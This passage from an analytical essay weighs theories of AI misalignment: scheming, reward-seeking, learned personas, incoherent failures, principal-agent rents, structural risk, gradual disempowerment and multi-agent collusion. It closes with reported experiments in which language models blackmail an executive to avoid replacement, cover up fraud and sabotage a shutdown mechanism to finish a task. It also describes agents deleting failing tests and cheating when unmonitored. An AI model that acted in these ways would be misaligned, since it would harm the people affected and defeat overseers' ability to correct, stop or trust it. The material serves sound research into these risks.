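The coding agent meets none of the conditions that make Stockfish's victory predictable. It has no known goal and no overwhelming advantage, and the engineers can change its permissions during a task. Someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone and someone who expects it to be harmless could read the same logs and agree on how likely the agent is to delete a test next month. If they did, learning who is right about superintelligence would not change the managers' estimate. A quiet month would also do little to settle the argument, since both of them expected it.

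One part of MIRI's argument applies to existing systems. MIRI holds that the persistence that makes an AI useful on long projects also makes it resist interference. If so, agents that are better at long tasks should also try harder to get round their engineers. The software company could test this by giving several models a long repair, withdrawing a permission halfway through, and counting how often each one looks for a way round the restriction instead of asking for help. If the better models did so more often, the result would fit MIRI's account, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that their developers rewarded finished work and paid little attention to how the models finished it. A model that kept working on every bug but stopped at the missing permission would be evidence that training can produce persistence on a task without resistance to interference, at least at that level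 of ability.

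## What training produces: rival accounts and their predictions

Whether better models would try harder to get around a missing permission depends on what they learned in training. The power-seeking theorems and Carlsmith's prerequisites don't specify what that is. We can use them to predict what the coding agent will do only if we assume something about its goals, and any goals it has came from training.

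Claims about training are easily confused with claims about deployment. "Capable agents protect themselves" could mean that an agent already in use works out that it can't finish its task if it is switched off. It could also mean that systems which avoided interruption scored better in training, and so learned to value staying on for its own sake. The first agent has no reason to resist shutdown once its task is done, but the second might resist even then, without ever having reasoned about shutdown. Training could produce the second agent only if systems could avoid interruption in the training tasks and scored better by doing so.

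Reward designers can also turn a means into an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. If reviewers rewarded the coding agent for every test it wrote, because they believe tests make software reliable, it could learn to write many tests that check nothing.

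### What reward does to a system

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximise reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that this is usually a mistake. Suppose someone trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens the steps that led to it, such as recognising litter and picking it up. The press doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot wasn't having any. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward, and he doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents in general.

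Turner disputes the objection that training must produce agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce creatures that aim to pass on genes. If a litter-collecting robot gets a reward exactly when litter reaches the bin, selecting for reward is equally selecting for binned litter. He also uses instrumental convergence in his argument. A clever robot that cares about litter would foresee that pressing its own reward button would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons, so it would leave the button alone to keep litter from piling up.

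Turner's argument covers methods that adjust a policy directly. Under ideal conditions, some other algorithms do lead to whatever earns the most reward, because they pass the value of a distant reward back through every state that leads to it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also said he had not yet analysed what happens when developers start from a language model. This gap matters for the coding agent because its model learned from a great deal of text, probably including text about rewards and grading, before anyone rewarded it. The model may already have had thoughts about scores that training could strengthen.

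Even if an agent doesn't care about reward, training may not determine which goal it learns. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) recalls an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, as with the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, but someone first had to notice that the coin was always at the right-hand end during training.

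Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that trained models practically never satisfy their objective exactly. They split the gap between a trained model and the best possible one, measured over all the situations the model will meet, into three parts:

gap = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings, estimation error because the training data are a limited sample, and approximation error because the network can't represent the ideal solution. None of these can be negative, so the gap is zero only if all three are zero. Estimation error explains the coin example, and also why a vision model trained on natural photographs may fail to recognise an insect without leaves behind it.

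Maier and colleagues conclude that, without a limit on optimisation, such gaps are liable to end in loss of control. This conclusion requires further premises, including instrumental convergence, because a gap can also be harmless, such as a habit of picking clumsy variable names.

### Four accounts of the coding agent

There are at least four accounts of what training leaves behind in a system like the coding agent.

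- It has long-term goals of its own, which reach beyond the current task. If it also understands how developers train it, it may perform well in order to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system that does this a schemer.
- It wants a high score on the current episode, which for Carlsmith means roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the system to do well. It doesn't care what happens afterwards.
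- It enacts a character that it learned from text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out this account, on which its conduct follows mostly from that character's traits.
- It has no steady aim when it fails. Its failures are largely incoherent, which means that they differ from one attempt to the next and do not add up to the pursuit of anything.

One model could fit several of these descriptions. It might usually play the role of a conscientious engineer, but try to maximize its score on tasks that resemble its training, and lose track of what it is doing on long tasks.

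### Motives that look alike in training

In the behavioural selection model, as described in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, "cognitive patterns" (whatever inside an AI drives its choices) survive into deployment through the actions they produce in training. There are three prominent accounts of which patterns survive. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or wants to survive selection, for its own sake. A schemer wants the same things as a means to some long-term goal. A kludge is a bundle of narrower aims and habits that happened to do well on the training tasks, such as flattering the user or writing the expected answers straight into the code. Because patterns are selected through the actions they produce, a developer who watches the AI during training may be unable to tell some of these apart.

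Suppose deleting a failing test earned full marks in training. The fitness-seeker deletes the test for the marks, the schemer because high marks get it deployed, and the kludge because deleting failing tests is one of its habits. If all three were certain to delete the test, observing the deletion would not help tell them apart.

The three accounts predict different behavior in deployment. A competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to score well as they became available. A schemer might disable the company's monitoring or tamper with the training of later models. A kludge is unlikely to carry out a strategy unlike anything in its training. Reports that models "hack" their rewards are therefore less informative to a company than they seem, because cheating on a test is compatible with all three accounts.

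*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges a large omission in the model, which leaves out what happens when an AI system reflects on its own motives. The essay says this reflection might turn out to be the dominant cause of those motives. It also predicts that motives will change during deployment, particularly once systems have better memories and can communicate with each other more effectively. And if several motives earn the same reward, selection by reward can't explain why a model ends up with one of them rather than another. One attempt to identify what else determines the motive relies on counting.

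### Do schemers outnumber the rest?

Carlsmith argues that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power later, a very wide variety of long-term goals would lead a system to perform well for that reason, which would make it a schemer. The other goals that produce good performance are much more specific, since they have to match what the training rewards. So there are in some sense more schemers that do well in training than non-schemers, and other things being equal, one might expect training to produce a schemer. He puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, that because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it.

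Belrose and Pope respond with a parody of the argument, which falsely predicts that trained networks won't generalise. A network that generalises has to answer new problems correctly, while one that merely fits its training data can answer them in any way. There are vastly more networks of the second kind, so by the parody's reasoning training should produce those. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to fill in the remaining answers is 19,999 raised to a power of nearly 100 million, and the network learned to add even though almost all of them are nonsense.

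Training can even reach the bad networks. Goldstein and colleagues trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, by rewarding them for failing on other examples. These networks were often close to the ones ordinary training finds. In one example, ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data, while the bad networks nearby stayed below 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into only "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a 50 per cent chance.

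One good reply from commenters on the essay is that the parody counts rules when it should count settings of a network's weights. Training searches over settings, and a simple rule corresponds to many more of them than a complicated one. Suppose 1,000 useless rules have one setting each and the correct rule has 9,000. Picking a rule at random will almost certainly give a useless one, but picking a setting at random gives the correct rule 90 per cent of the time. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks generalise, so the parody doesn't refute this version of the argument. But using it to argue for scheming would require knowing how many settings produce schemers and how many produce honest systems, and so far people have only intuitions about that.

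The other reply is that schemers differ from networks that fail to generalise. More training problems expose a network that has only memorised the old ones, but a schemer gets the new problems right too, whatever its final goal, because good performance serves that goal. Moving the coin worked on an agent that didn't know it was in training, but a schemer would fetch the coin wherever it was. This reply seems right, but it assumes a system that already understands its training and plans far ahead. The same commenter accepts that for a system without those abilities, counting goals provides negligible evidence of doom.

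Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network contains a separate goal that could be replaced with any of a million others while the rest of the system stayed the same. They imagine a hospital system that drafts many operating plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough drafts, it would pick odd plans that fool the classifier, such as one in which staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate, rather than scheme to prevent lawsuits. If the coding agent is more like this than like a planner with a replaceable goal, counting its possible goals makes little sense. However, the example shows only that such systems are possible, not that developers will build no other kind.

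Carlsmith himself gives several reasons why training might work against scheming. Until a system understands its situation, training penalises any long-term goal that makes it give up reward now. A schemer also has to spend effort working out why it should play along and watching for a chance to stop, which may reduce its performance, and developers could increase this effect with time pressure. Playing along also might not protect the schemer's goal, because training keeps adjusting the system, and once every long-term goal leads to the same good behaviour, the rewards don't favour keeping any particular one.

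Carlsmith nevertheless puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent, while Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1 per cent or less. The two estimates are not directly comparable. His is for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained by ordinary methods on varied long tasks. Theirs is for scheming that arises spontaneously in future systems. If a future system had a one in ten chance of meeting Carlsmith's conditions, and scheming were impossible without them, his estimate would imply a 2.5 per cent chance of scheming, still at least 25 times theirs.

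*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of counting arguments, with the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. The developer's records of the coding agent's tasks, grading and behaviour during training might provide such a reason.

### Insecure code and a bad character

The persona account starts from how developers make a language model. They first train it to predict text of every kind. To predict what a politician or a character in a novel will say next, the model has to represent that person's beliefs and aims. Later training then refines one character, the assistant. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, infer from this that training on an example response makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

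The rule would explain emergent misalignment, a result that surprised many researchers. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. The model then expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world, although no training example was about either. On the persona account, someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably not a decent engineer, and the model generalises from the code to the kind of person who would write it.

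Bayes' theorem gives a rough picture, using invented numbers. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to the assistant being a careful engineer and 1 per cent to its being a saboteur. A careful engineer would add an unrequested security hole to one program in 1,000, and a saboteur would add one to every second program. After a single example of such a hole, the probability of the saboteur rises to 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 per cent. If the user had asked for an insecure program, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would have written one, and the probability would have stayed at 1 per cent.

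Researchers have found this second effect too. When the prompts explicitly request insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Developers call this technique inoculation prompting. A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to write bad code on request, and later users don't request it. That would explain why the model doesn't become broadly misaligned, but not why training on unrequested insecure code leads a model to talk of taking over the world.

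Later, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked inside OpenAI's GPT-4o to study emergent misalignment and found an internal feature that they named the "toxic persona". It was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning the feature up strengthened the misaligned behaviour, and turning it down suppressed that behaviour. This is better evidence than the behaviour alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. Tice and colleagues (2026) changed the text a model first learns from. The resulting assistant behaved worse when that text included more descriptions of AI behaving badly, and better when it included more descriptions of AI behaving well.

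These findings affect how to interpret apparent evidence of instrumental convergence. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 by saying, in effect, that it must not reveal its secret goal. The model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. They find it extremely implausible that training rewarded such a goal, and think the model drew on stories about AI. Likewise, the model that wrote insecure code need not have reasoned that power would help it write more insecure code.

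The evidence doesn't show that the assistant character is the only agent in the model, and Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it is. At one extreme of the possibilities they consider, the model has aims of its own and merely plays the assistant. At the other, it is like a neutral simulator in which the assistant is the only agent. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch characters until a user stays, and would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

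One of their experiments doesn't fit easily with the simplest version of this account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide between asking for help with a harmless probability problem (heads) and asking for help poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many variants, the model without assistant training typically gave the two about equal chances. So the assistant's preferences affected even the text of the user's message.

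The account is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues suggest that when a model makes a mistake no person would make, the mistake is a failed attempt to portray a sensible character, caused by the model's limited ability. That may be true, but an assumption like this can protect a theory from almost any contrary evidence. They also accept that longer training on tasks could produce agency that does not come from any character, as happens in programs that learn chess from scratch by playing.

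### Failures without an aim

To tell a wrong aim from an unsteady one, the software company could give the agent the same task many times. Statisticians split average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right waiting time for a network request is 10 seconds. One agent always sets it to 16. Another sets it to 4 half the time and to 16 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 36, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The incoherence account predicts that the serious failures of AI systems will mostly resemble the second agent's.

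Existing models show signs of this. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* observes that current systems tend to fail in very long contexts, where their errors accumulate instead of getting corrected.

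A failure that looks erratic can have a steady cause. Marks and colleagues attribute the arithmetic answer to a strong bias towards saying no to simple yes-or-no questions about sums. An agent that cheats only when its inputs suggest nobody is checking would also look inconsistent to an observer who didn't know what triggered the cheating. High variance is evidence against a steady aim only if the conditions were the same each time.

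Incoherence would make some harms much less likely than others. An agent can wipe a database in one careless step, but a scheme that takes 20 steps requires it to keep the same aim throughout. If the agent keeps its aim with probability 0.9 at each step, independently, it does so for all 20 steps only about 12 per cent of the time. At 0.99 per step, it does so about 82 per cent of the time. A modest gain in consistency could therefore make long schemes much more likely, and developers are working for such gains because customers want agents that finish long jobs. Karwowski and Douglas's proof that reinforcement learning reduces one kind of incoherence also suggests that training could make agents more consistent.

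### What each account predicts for the coding agent

The company could try to tell the accounts apart by changing one condition at a time. It could give the agent two tests that contradict each other, so that no honest repair passes both. It could tell the agent that nobody will review its changes, or cancel a repair halfway through and assign an unrelated task. It would need to repeat each trial many times, because a single deleted test is consistent with every account.

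The hardest pair to tell apart is a schemer that sees no good opportunity and an assistant with the character of an honest engineer. Both would report the contradictory tests, work carefully even when no one reviews the work, and drop the cancelled repair. Their behaviour would differ only when the schemer believes it has a real chance, which it won't believe if it recognises that it is in a trial.

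The table includes the kludge as well, since its habits could be perfectly consistent and still serve no larger goal.

| Account | The tests cannot be passed honestly | The agent believes nobody is watching | Engineers change the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term goals of its own | Does whatever it expects will keep it trusted and in use | Seeks access or influence if the chance looks good enough, and otherwise works as before | Accepts the new task and keeps its hidden goal |
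| High scores | Tampers with the tests if it expects the result to count as a pass | Cheats more if a score still depends on the result | Pursues the new score, though it may resist if the change costs it the old one |
| Kludge | Repeats tricks that worked in training, such as writing in the expected answers | Changes little, unless its habits depended on signs of supervision | Applies old habits where they don't fit |
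| Learned character | Reports the problem if the character is an honest engineer, and cheats if it is a cheat | Acts as that character would when alone | Shows the same traits in the new task, including any dishonesty |
| Largely incoherent failures | Reports, cheats or gives up, with no pattern across identical runs | Fails in the same scattered ways, with fewer failures caught | Makes more mistakes if the task is longer or less familiar, in no common direction |

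## Delegation, competition and groups of agents

How the coding agent's work turns out depends on the goals that training gives the model, how much of the work the engineers check, how fast competitors release their products, and which other agents use the same repository. Economists and political scientists have theories about delegation, competition and groups, but these too need extra facts before they predict anything about one company.

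### Delegating work that nobody fully sees

In a principal-agent model, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent), who may want something different and whose actions the principal can only partly observe. For example, a homeowner can see that a builder has put up a wall, but not whether the work needed three weeks. An agency rent is the profit an agent makes from what the principal can't see.

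The agent's gain from hidden action depends on how much the principal checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent wants computing time for some purpose of its own. Doing a task properly takes ten hours of computing. The agent could do a superficial job in four and keep the other six. The company checks a share q of the tasks, and if it catches the agent, it takes back the six hours and withdraws future computing time worth L hours. The expected gain from cheating on one task is

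gain = 6(1 − q) − Lq

If L is 24, the gain changes like this:

| Share of tasks checked | Agent's expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 6 hours |
| 10 per cent | 3 hours |
| 20 per cent | 0 |
| 30 per cent | −3 hours |

An agent that cares only about its computing time cheats if the company checks less than a fifth of the work. If reviewers recognise only half of the superficial work they check, that threshold rises to two-fifths.

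The company could also check less and give the agent more to lose. If it checks only 10 per cent of tasks, L has to be at least 54 hours. If the company can take away only the job itself, the job must be worth that much more to the agent than its next best option, and this surplus is a rent. But hidden action doesn't always produce a rent. Carlier and Davidson (2020) at first wrote in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* that agents will get some rents. They changed "will" to "could" after a reader pointed to a standard model in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent gets none.

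The example also assumes that the agent wants spare computing time, knows how often the company checks, and adjusts its behaviour to match, which real models may not do. Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave two older OpenAI models a simple online shopping task, and both overrode the objectives of the person they were acting for. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in what each party knew, while the newer GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training.

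### Are smarter agents worse agents?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints to the police, while people gradually lose control of where society is going. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this doesn't fit what economists know about delegation. He finds it plausible that losses from delegation grow roughly in step with the value of the work. Christiano's scenario, as he reads it, requires losses to grow so much faster than that value that better AI leaves people far worse off.

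Hanson writes that economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden information, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet predict only modest rents. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with more capable advisers.

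Stuart Armstrong answers in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that advisers have deposed many child monarchs. Economic models mostly describe agents working under strong institutions that punish serious betrayal, and such institutions might not be able to restrain very advanced AI.

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't require enormous rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and the danger would come later, if they used that wealth in a conflict with people. Principal-agent models cover how much an agent can extract, but not how it then uses that wealth.

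Carlier and Davidson also considered the older scenario in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anyone expected. Nearly all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. In an example from Stuart Russell, somebody asks a machine to stop the oceans from turning acidic, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A model that assumes the principal already knows about that reaction leaves out the problem. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, and they warn that small changes in the assumptions greatly change the results in this field.

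Hanson objected that the same complaint applies to any theory, since all theories rest on assumptions. He added that human principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so anyone who thinks this matters so much should model it. Carlier and Davidson replied that, according to the economists they consulted, the conclusions of such models follow almost immediately from the assumptions. Hanson answered that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful. He also said his claim was that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different, not that the literature is strong evidence against high rents.

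That is reasonable for the coding agent, whose engineers know most of what it can do and can switch it off. It is less reasonable for a system that can do things nobody has thought of, because the models leave out that case.

The factors that raise or lower the rent carry over best. Rents tend to be larger for complex tasks, which are harder to monitor, and smaller where agents compete for the work. But anyone with the hardware can run another copy of a model, which can affect rents in both directions. Each copy is easy to replace, which should keep rents low, but copies may also find it easier to coordinate, which would make them harder to manage.

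### Harm without a culprit

Suppose the software company's competitors begin releasing new versions twice as fast, and its managers respond by halving the time for code review. In the earlier example of the deleted tests, reviewers missed one deletion in ten, and the chance of at least one bad change in a year was about 70 per cent. If they now miss two in ten, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. The model and its propensities have not changed, and a new manager would face the same competition.

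In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that analysts overlook such cases when they sort AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as the person who abused the system or the component that failed. A structural perspective covers the incentives that made that step likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to asking why a slope became so steep instead of what set off the avalanche.

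Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its rivals, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. A better vision system would not have removed those pressures.

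Technology can also create the pressure while working as intended. According to one disputed account of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war.

Structural risk is a poor category for sorting cases, because malice, carelessness and incentives usually act together. The decision to switch off Uber's brake, for example, could also count as negligence. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that the category has vague boundaries if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important. Competition doesn't always increase risk. A company that sells software to hospitals might lose customers by cutting its reviews. Predicting what its managers will do requires knowing what those customers notice and pay for.

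### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seeking power in a coordinated way. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. They think people underestimate how much this second reason matters because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need human work.

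In the United States, around 60 per cent of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of output. People can buy coffee mostly because they earn money by doing something useful. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

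If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and governments fear falling behind other governments. Wages shrink, and people lose influence as consumers, taxpayers and strikers. Attempts to protect people in one area may weaken them in another. For example, a state that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income makes up for lost wages, but its citizens then rely for money on a state that no longer depends on them. All this could happen even if every AI system does what its users ask.

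The mechanism therefore doesn't require instrumental convergence, but it does depend on assumptions about how completely AI can replace people, how fierce the competition is, and whether those losing influence can act together in time.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes the economic step. Even without wages, people would own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If the AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. He grants that most people might lose their influence, since a small minority owns most of the capital. But he can't see why the few people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs if their AI advisers told them the truth about where things were heading. He guesses that everyone being disempowered even though AI is aligned is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe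 caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks a slow process would leave time to respond.

Kulveit and colleagues' point about the state partly answers this, because investments and tax revenue protect people only as long as a government enforces their claims. Whether leaders could coordinate is harder to say. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one co-author says his view depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. He isn't sure whether small states in an arms race would use brilliant AI diplomats to reach a settlement, or whether the diplomats would race to make binding threats first.

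In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different objection, that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organise and resist, and the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major conflict before it arrives. This makes it less plausible that the scenario would unfold smoothly, though resistance could also fail or do damage of its own. A forecast would have to include resistance in either case.

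### Agents that deal with each other

Companies increasingly run several agents at once. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two coding agents both want working software, but one updates a library while the other rewrites the program to suit the old version.
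- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Agents working for two teams keep cancelling each other's jobs on a shared server.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people don't want them to. An agent that reviews code passes another agent's deleted tests, and gets its own changes passed in return.

Aligning each agent with its user does not prevent the second kind, since the two teams want different things. The first kind shows a limit of the principal-agent approach. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) attributes the gap between what a principal intended and what a system does to hidden information combined with misaligned goals. But the two agents that disagree about the library share a goal and fail only because neither knows what the other is doing.

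Groups can also fail because their members are too similar. If two reviewers each miss one bad change in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 100. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they may both miss the same one in ten, in which case the second review adds nothing.

An experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite shows why tests of a single agent may not reveal how a group will behave. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market. Without any way to communicate, the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually raised them again.

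Some invented daily profits show how this can happen with two sellers:

| | Rival charges a high price | Rival charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges a high price | 10 | 2 |
| Seller charges a low price | 18 | 6 |

Against a rival whose price never changes, the low price always earns more, so a tester would see the program undercut the rival. In a second test, the rival answers any price cut by charging the low price forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the high price is then worth 10 ÷ 0.1, or 100, while cutting it is worth 18 on the first day and 54 for all later days, or 72 in total. The program therefore does better by keeping its price high, and customers pay the higher price. Its goal in both tests is to earn as much as possible.

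These were small learning programs, not language models, and we can't infer from the result how often coding agents would collude. But the result is a reason for the company to test its agents together.

### Four facts about the group

Suppose the company adds a second agent to review the first one's changes, and the managers want to know whether the reviewer will approve changes that delete tests. They would have to find out who interacts with whom, what each party can observe, what each gains, and who can withdraw.

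If both agents run on the same model, they may share blind spots. If the reviewing agent sees only the finished code and not the list of deleted files, it can miss a deletion even when it is trying to review the code well. An agent whose training rewarded getting changes approved quickly also has a reason to pass a doubtful one, unlike an agent whose training rewarded finding faults. And if the two agents review each other's work repeatedly and can recognise each other, they can exchange favours or punish each other, as in the market.

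People easily overlook the right to withdraw because everyone has it at first. In the first month, the engineers can switch the reviewing agent off and read the changes themselves. Two years later, the company may have dismissed the people who knew the code well enough to do that, and its competitors may be releasing software faster than any human can review it. The engineers would still have permission to switch the agent off, but the company might no longer be able to manage without it.

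## What tests and real incidents show about the theories

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about machines that resist shutdown long before anyone had one to test. Researchers can now put a trained model in a situation where it faces shutdown, count how often it resists, and change the conditions to see which explanation fits.

### Blackmail at an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave sixteen models from several developers a job handling email at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system and was having an affair. The model could accept the replacement or threaten to expose the affair. The researchers varied two pressures on the model, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the company's plans and the goal in the model's instructions.

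Either pressure alone led some models to misbehave, and no model misbehaved when both were absent. When both were present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent, while some other models did this much less often.

Instrumental convergence fits the comparison with the control, since the models misbehaved only when something threatened them or their goals. Another version of the test fits the theory less well. The model had no explicit goal, and the emails said its replacement would have exactly the same priorities, yet most models still resorted to blackmail. An agent that wants to survive only for the sake of its goal has little reason to fight a successor that will pursue the same goal. Some models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad. Others distrusted the description of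 the new model, or made up a rule that permitted self-preservation. Lynch and colleagues thought the cause was probably a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

It is also hard to explain why some models blackmail more often than others with a theory about competent agents in general. Carlsmith's framework allows for this difference because models can vary in how strong their aversion to blackmail is. But unless someone measures that aversion separately, this explanation only restates that some models blackmail more often.

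*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later reran a version of the scene, with an inbox of 11 emails and up to 22 turns, on two Qwen models trained to believe facts supplied in the prompt. Without a goal, the models blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs (18 per cent). This rose to 23 of 60 when the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, included a goal that put results above ethics. With the other three goals, the models blackmailed in only 19 of 180 runs (11 per cent). If they had blackmailed mainly to protect whatever goal they had, every goal would probably have raised the rate. The models and samples were small, but the results suggest that permission to ignore ethics mattered more than having a goal.

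Models also do serious wrong when their own survival is not threatened. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that Lynch and colleagues tested whether an agent would turn against a company with legitimate interests. Its own tests set the company's interests against the law, and agents covered up fraud and violent crime to benefit the company. These agents were, if anything, too loyal. Like the blackmailing agent, they may give too little weight to the people they harm when an assigned objective is at stake.

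### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The research group Palisade tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), AI researchers had predicted for decades that smarter systems would learn to prevent their own shutdown so they could finish their assigned tasks. Palisade gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it.

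Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. According to *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. The rate differed substantially between models and depended on the wording of the prompt. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

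Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, asked whether the models wanted to survive or were confused about which instruction came first. They built a similar test at Google DeepMind and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
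| Told that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7 per cent looks worse than it is, because anything other than going straight on to the shutdown counted as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early. In the last three versions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each.

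The models did not resist after finishing the maths, and they did not resist harder when they faced deletion. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have done both. The results therefore count against an innate survival drive in these models, but they fit resistance aimed at finishing a task, which instrumental convergence would predict.

In the comments, one reader defended that interpretation, arguing that the models recognized that staying on would help with the task but gave more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the two researchers replied that this was a narrow kind of convergence, tied to a goal the user had just supplied. He worries much more about a lasting goal that a model carries from one session to the next, because a developer could control a supplied goal by adding constraints that take precedence. The reader thought the difference hardly mattered. If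 survival is useful for nearly every goal, a model can rediscover the same reason to resist in each new session, without any lasting goal.

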